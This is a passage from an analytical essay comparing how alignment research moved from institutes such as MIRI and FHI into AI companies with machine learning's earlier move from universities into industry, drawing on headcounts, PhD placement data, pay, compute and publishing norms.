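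Adding ten people to DeepMind would raise the companies' share by only about one percentage point. The definition of safety work makes a much larger difference. Olson (2026) wrote in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The website Mentat gives the figure behind her column as 373 people out of more than 11,000 at four companies, or about 3.4%, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. That is four times as many people as in the September 2025 head count, which covered its own set of four companies. According to Mentat, the tally doesn't define a safety role, so it may include people who moderate content or write policy.

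In his survey, Gavin listed the everyday work of shaping a model's answers, including RLHF, under "prosaic alignment" and guessed that about 1,000 full-time equivalents did it in 2023. He hesitated to call it a research agenda and said it used a large fraction of the AI industry's resources. If those people count as alignment researchers, most alignment researchers work at companies.

| What counts | Companies' share |
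|---|---|
| Teams that Thomas and Eli listed in 2022 | About 35% |
| FTEs in the September 2025 head count | 15% |
| The same head count, with the 373 people from 2026 in place of its company figures | 41% |
| The same head count, plus Gavin's 1,000 people, if all of them worked at companies | 67% |

The last two rows mix different years and methods, so they are only illustrations. But they show that the companies' share can range from a seventh to two-thirds, depending mostly on whether work that makes a chatbot behave better counts as alignment research, which more careful counting can't settle.

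The most reasonable estimate for 2022 is that companies employed about a third of alignment researchers, narrowly defined. That fits Thomas and Eli's list, and using the estimate of 300 FTEs for that year gives 28% to 30%. Either way, most alignment researchers still worked elsewhere, even though the largest teams were inside companies.

### People, papers and citations

Counting people, papers and citations can give three different answers about the same researchers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which covers AI researchers in general, found that industry researchers publish less than academics but receive twice as many citations on average.

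Suppose that a field has 20 researchers at institutes and 10 at companies. Each institute researcher writes two papers a year and collects 40 citations. Each company researcher writes one paper and collects 80. The companies then have:

- 33% of the people (10 of 30)
- 20% of the papers (10 of 50)
- 50% of the citations (800 of 1,600)

Companies produced half of the field's most cited papers but a fifth of all its papers. This may partly explain why their teams seemed so dominant by 2023, although nobody has shown that the same ratio holds in alignment research.

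Riedel and Deibel warned against relying on citations at all, because citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. They also noticed that papers on the edge of the field, such as those on interpretability, can be the most cited because they interest a wider audience. Work on language models also interests a wider audience than work on, for example, how an agent can trust its successors.

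There is clearer evidence of the decline in that older kind of work than of who employs the researchers. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations made up 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. The share of papers on threats or on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Gavin saw the same change from inside the field, and wrote in 2023 that the active research programmes had changed completely in the five years since he started.

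The starting figure is shaky. The 2020 percentages could come from as few as 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, and *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. A falling share also doesn't mean that people stopped doing the work. Six papers would be 0.6% of a thousand, so MIRI's old subject could have stayed the same size while the rest of the field grew.

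## Compared with machine learning's move into industry

Machine learning researchers had been leaving universities for industry for years before DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams. If alignment researchers moved into companies a little later for the same reasons, their move needs no separate explanation.

The two best-known moves from universities to industry in machine learning came in 2013. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a startup from his laboratory to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Later that year, Yann LeCun of New York University joined Facebook to set up an AI laboratory while keeping his professorship. Both had worked for decades on neural networks, which had just become the most promising method in AI. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, describes Hinton's move as the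 start of a wider reorganisation of AI research around large technology firms.

### How far machine learning moved

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured machine learning's move into industry in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in *Science*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
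| AI faculty whom companies hired away from universities | Baseline (2006) | About eight times as many |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that industry, alone or with a university, held the record on 20 standard tests | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The PhD figures cover North American universities, which have the best data. According to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), the researchers based the conference figure on 115,234 papers by 220,232 authors. They matched names automatically by counting the letter changes needed to turn one name into another. They measured a model's size by its number of parameters, which is also a rough guide to the computing power behind it.

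The eightfold rise in faculty hiring started from a very small number. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that they counted 221 at North American universities, or about 15 a year.

The conference figure favors industry because it counts any paper with at least one author who works for a company. In natural language processing, 27.65% of papers from 2000 to 2024 had an industry author, but only 2.68% had only industry authors, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). Most papers with an industry author in that field were therefore joint work with universities. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors would give companies a much smaller share.

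*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of who employed them. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, 48% of these researchers worked in industry in 2001, twelve years before Hinton moved to Google, and 68% did in 2019. Machine learning's shift was therefore an increase of 20 percentage points in a field that companies had long taken part in. In alignment, by contrast, companies went from having no team in 2014 to employing about a third of the researchers in 2022.

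### What has happened since 2020

Industry still builds nearly all the leading models, but it now hires a smaller share of new PhDs and publishes a smaller share of prominent papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits companies with 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities with one.

Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government, the share choosing industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Stanford HAI sees the fall as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. The yearly counts give this view some support, since the number of new PhDs going to companies hardly changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145. But new PhDs may not stay in their first jobs, and universities have not regained the people who left earlier.

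Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. These conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a smaller share can still mean more papers. Other measures fell at around the same time:

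- Companies funded 11% of AI papers in 2020 and 9% in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025).
- Industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

AI preprints, which researchers post online before formal publication, don't show the same fall. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found an industry author on about 36% of the 2024 preprints with a known affiliation and about 35% of those from 2025. But more than a third of the 2025 preprints had no identifiable affiliation, so the true share could be quite different.

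Companies may publish less of their research. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards and took out 530% more patents. Paper counts will therefore increasingly understate industry's size as more researchers join it, which is a reason to compare the two fields mainly by counting people.

### The two histories on one timeline

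The percentages below are industry's share of the new AI PhDs who went into industry, academia or government, calculated from Stanford HAI's yearly counts.

| Year | New AI PhDs going to industry | Machine learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 56% | Hinton joins Google and LeCun joins Facebook | MIRI and FHI are the main institutes |
| 2014 | 63% | Google buys DeepMind | MIRI publishes its technical agenda |
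| 2016 | 67% | Google and Facebook are taking a growing share of researchers from top universities | DeepMind and OpenAI begin visible safety research |
| 2017 | 65% | Moves from universities to industry speed up | Christiano joins OpenAI, and Leike is at DeepMind |
| 2018 | 68% | Industry's share of conference papers nears its peak | MIRI stops publishing most of its results |
| 2020 | 70% | 38% of papers at leading conferences have an industry author | Oxford freezes FHI's hiring, and MIRI's main project fails |
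| 2021 | 69% | Industry builds 96% of the largest models | Anthropic and ARC open |
| 2022 | 77% | Industry's share of new PhDs peaks | Companies employ about a third of alignment researchers, narrowly defined |
| 2023 | 72% | Industry's share of new PhDs begins to fall | OpenAI announces Superalignment |

A useful rule is to date a field's move into industry from the first year when someone who had helped shape its main approach left a university or institute and continued with that approach at a company. The first hire can't mark the start of machine learning's move, because companies employed AI researchers long before 2013.

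By this rule, machine learning's move into industry started in 2013 with Hinton and LeCun, and alignment's started four years later, in 2017, when Christiano finished his doctorate and joined OpenAI. He had coined the term "prosaic alignment" the year before. Leike, who had spent time at FHI, was at DeepMind by then, so the date would be the same even if OpenAI did not count as a company in 2017.

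Alignment research moved into companies three to six years after machine learning did, depending on who is counted as having shaped each field. Andrew Ng of Stanford helped start Google Brain in 2011, and counting him would put machine learning's move two years earlier. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, but he came from Google, not from a university or institute.

A different kind of rule for dating the start of a migration would change the lag much more. If a migration starts when companies employ a third of the researchers, the lag would be more than 20 years, since machine learning had passed that point by 2001 and alignment reached it around 2022. If it starts when moves to industry speed up, there would be no lag. Evidence from Akcigit and colleagues puts machine learning's start under that rule in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern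 language models.

The rule based on leading researchers seems the fairest because it identifies when a field's central work became available inside companies. But it relies on very few people, two in the case of alignment.

### Compute and data

Computing power separated universities from companies in machine learning before it did so in alignment. In 2021 industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. Canadian academics' demand for graphics processors on the national research network had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the network could meet only a fifth of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that people might worry about academics being "priced out", and that his research suggested this was happening.

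Access to compute can't explain machine learning's earliest moves into industry, though. In 2010 industry built only about a tenth of the largest models, yet 76 of that year's 154 new AI PhDs went to companies. Alignment researchers likewise joined DeepMind and OpenAI when they could still have run their published experiments on university computers. In both fields, the need for company computers came after the first moves and probably made later ones more common.

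*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki and three colleagues, has the best evidence about who moved. They followed 60,701 researchers whose papers they could trace for at least five years, and identified each person's employer in a given year by the affiliation on most of their papers that year. They found that 4,751 of the researchers, about 8%, moved from academia to industry.

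The researchers then estimated how much different traits changed a person's rate of moving in any given year. The estimate for having published a deep learning paper that year was 0.568, which means deep learning researchers moved at a rate 76% higher than otherwise similar colleagues (e^0.568 ≈ 1.76). This fits the idea that people needed companies' data and computers. But when the researchers also accounted for citations, number of papers and links to other authors, the estimate fell to 0.177, or a rate about 19% higher. Much of the apparent effect of deep learning therefore arose because companies hired highly cited people, and many highly cited people worked on deep learning.

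Data mattered less in alignment than in machine learning. Technology companies collect enormous amounts of user data that universities can't easily obtain, partly for privacy reasons. But early work on human feedback used comparisons that OpenAI and DeepMind paid people to make, and a university with a grant could have paid for them too. Companies gained a real data advantage only at the very end of 2022, when large numbers of people were talking to their chatbots.

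### Pay

The Becker Friedman Institute reports that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and later $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from about $0.3 million to about $1.5 million a year. The institute also reports that researchers who moved to industry saw their earnings rise by 63% compared with similar people who changed jobs within academia.

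These figures can't show how many people moved for the money. The same companies offered higher pay and better computers, and Jurowetzki and his colleagues had no salary data to help them separate the two motives.

In alignment, the natural comparison is between OpenAI and MIRI, because both were nonprofits that had to publish tax filings listing their best-paid staff. OpenAI's filing for 2016 lists pay of about $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, its research director, and more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, who joined that March. MIRI spent $947,787 in total in 2014, when it had eight employees, which would be less than $119,000 each even if all of it had gone to pay. Sutskever's pay was about twice MIRI's total spending, though the filings are two years apart and MIRI grew in between.

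This comparison is less damaging to MIRI than it looks, because neither Sutskever nor Goodfellow came to OpenAI mainly to work on alignment, and tax filings don't list the pay of ordinary researchers. The comparison also can't continue into the years when the alignment teams grew, because from March 2019 most of OpenAI's staff worked for its for-profit company, which doesn't publish such filings.

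The pay gap between institutes and companies also mattered only to people choosing between them. Amodei and Chris Olah both came from Google Brain, so their realistic alternative was a salary at another technology company. Pay probably had an indirect effect by helping to draw machine learning researchers into companies, where some later worked on alignment. It explains less well why people left MIRI or FHI, since the known departures mostly followed a failed project and a hiring freeze.

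FHI is a partial exception, because Oxford's pay scales would have made it hard to match a company's offer.

### Careers and the freedom to publish

In Akcigit and colleagues' data, young researchers made most of the moves out of universities, and they went mainly to large, old companies. The median AI researcher in industry was 37 in 2019, down from 39 in 2001, while the median age in universities stayed at 42. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who left a university with a similar one who stayed, and found that the leavers rose about five percentage points higher in the yearly citation ranking. That advantage slowly shrank and would have disappeared after roughly ten years.

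Machine learning researchers who preferred a university could still hope for a permanent job there. Fortune (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, company laboratories often let established academics keep their university posts part-time, although professors disagree about whether this has become less common. Alignment researchers had far fewer options outside companies, so a company offered them a career as well as a salary. FHI's contracts lasted two or three years, hardly any universities had a post in the subject, and MIRI's private research left its staff with few papers to show another employer.

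Of the causes of the two moves, publishing worked most differently. Companies attracted academics, who care about their standing among other scientists, by letting them publish. But anyone who left a university for a company gave up some control over what they could publish. Jurowetzki and his colleagues report that in December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its work on AI ethics, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. They also report that almost 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her.

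A researcher who left MIRI for an AI company after 2018 probably gained freedom to publish. MIRI kept most of its results private by choice, while DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published many of their alignment papers. The companies were more open than MIRI between 2018 and 2022, but they have become more secretive since.

### The wish to influence

Studies of machine learning's move into industry hardly mention researchers wanting to influence the companies they joined. Brookings attributes industry's lead to its data, computing power and skilled staff. Jurowetzki and his colleagues consider researchers who prefer corporate life, researchers who need better equipment, and companies that seek out star researchers. Some ethics researchers in industry may well have hoped to change what their employers did, but they were a small share of the many researchers who moved.

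The wish to do good was a common enough motive in alignment that 80,000 Hours built career advice on it and Open Philanthropy spent $30 million on it. It is the clearest difference between the causes of alignment's move into companies and those of machine learning's. It is hard to measure, because people like to say they took a well-paid job to do good.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

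| Cause | Machine learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Strong from the mid-2010s, weak before | Weak until 2020, then strong for work on the largest models |
| Data | Strong, because companies held their users' data | Weak until companies had popular chatbots |
| Pay | Strong for the best-known researchers | Mostly indirect, through machine learning's own move |
| Career prospects | Moderate, because universities still offered permanent jobs | Strong, because almost no one else did |
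| Freedom to publish | Attracted people at first, later a cost of moving | In the companies' favour compared with MIRI after 2018 |
| Wish to influence | Little evidence | Strong for some people, by their own account |

### What each field left behind

Universities lost many good machine learning researchers but continued to work on the subject. In 2024 academia still produced 68.1% of AI publications with a known affiliation, against 11.5% from industry, according to Stanford HAI. Professors kept training the people companies hired, but Gofman and Jin found that students at universities that lost AI professors later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money, most likely because they had learned less about AI. The effect was significant when universities lost tenured professors or deep learning specialists.

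MIRI awarded no degrees, and FHI supervised only a few young researchers within a philosophy faculty. When MIRI gave up its project and FHI closed, no department had a duty to replace their staff and keep teaching the subject. CHAI at Berkeley was the main exception. A field based on two donor-funded institutes can lose much of its base through a few decisions by their leaders or by a university. Machine learning has hundreds of departments, so no comparable decision could have removed so much of its base.

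The lack of an academic base also affected recruitment. Companies hired machine learning researchers from the universities that had trained them, but they couldn't hire many alignment researchers this way because so few existed. Most members of the companies' alignment teams had probably come to the subject through machine learning. Machine learning's move into industry had already put skilled people and large models inside a few companies, and alignment research grew there once some of those people took it up.

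Alignment research's move into companies was partly a by-product of machine learning's earlier move, rather than simply a later repeat of it. If deep learning had stayed mainly in universities, alignment researchers who wanted to run experiments might have gathered at Berkeley or Stanford. That was plausible in 2016, when half the organisations behind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were universities.

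The response to the loss also differed. Ahmed and colleagues hoped governments would restore the balance in machine learning. They pointed to a US proposal for a public research cloud and to Canada's research chairs, which pay top academics well enough for many to stay. They thought the important thing was that people outside companies could check industry's models or build alternatives in the public interest, not that universities had any particular share of AI research.

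Within a few years, donors to alignment research were funding nonprofits such as ARC, METR and Redwood Research, which grew alongside the company teams. Unlike FHI, these nonprofits could hire software engineers and pay for computers without a philosophy faculty's approval. They still depend on donors, as MIRI and FHI did, and those that test the newest models also depend on the companies for access. Machine learning has nothing quite like them on this scale, and nonprofits produced only 4.6% of AI publications in 2024.

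### How far small numbers limit the comparison

Machine learning is hundreds of times larger than alignment research. Jurowetzki and his colleagues could compare thousands of people who moved with tens of thousands who stayed, which let them estimate the effect of one trait while holding others constant. The alignment institutes had about five technical researchers in 2014, so one departure would have been a 20% loss.

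A count of departures could prove little. Suppose that 25 people held technical posts at MIRI and FHI over the whole period, and that each had an 8% chance of moving to an AI company, the rate in the machine learning study. On average two would move, but the number would be anywhere from none to four about 95% of the time. If the true chance were 16%, four or fewer would move about 63% of the time. Four departures would therefore be consistent with alignment researchers moving at the rate in the machine learning study or at twice that rate.

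The same limit applies to timing. If Christiano had stayed at Berkeley and Leike had taken a university post, the rule used here might have dated alignment's move into companies to 2021 or later, though OpenAI and DeepMind would have had safety teams anyway. No one person's choice in 2013, not even Hinton's, mattered that much to machine learning, because industry was already hiring more than half of new PhDs.

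Motives are easier to study in alignment because fewer people were involved. Economists have to use citations and job records to infer why 4,751 people left academia, because there are too many to ask. The people who started the company alignment teams are few enough that many of their reasons are on record in interviews, essays and grant documents. Those accounts are often self-serving, and some date from years later, but they are better evidence of motive than any rate of movement could be.
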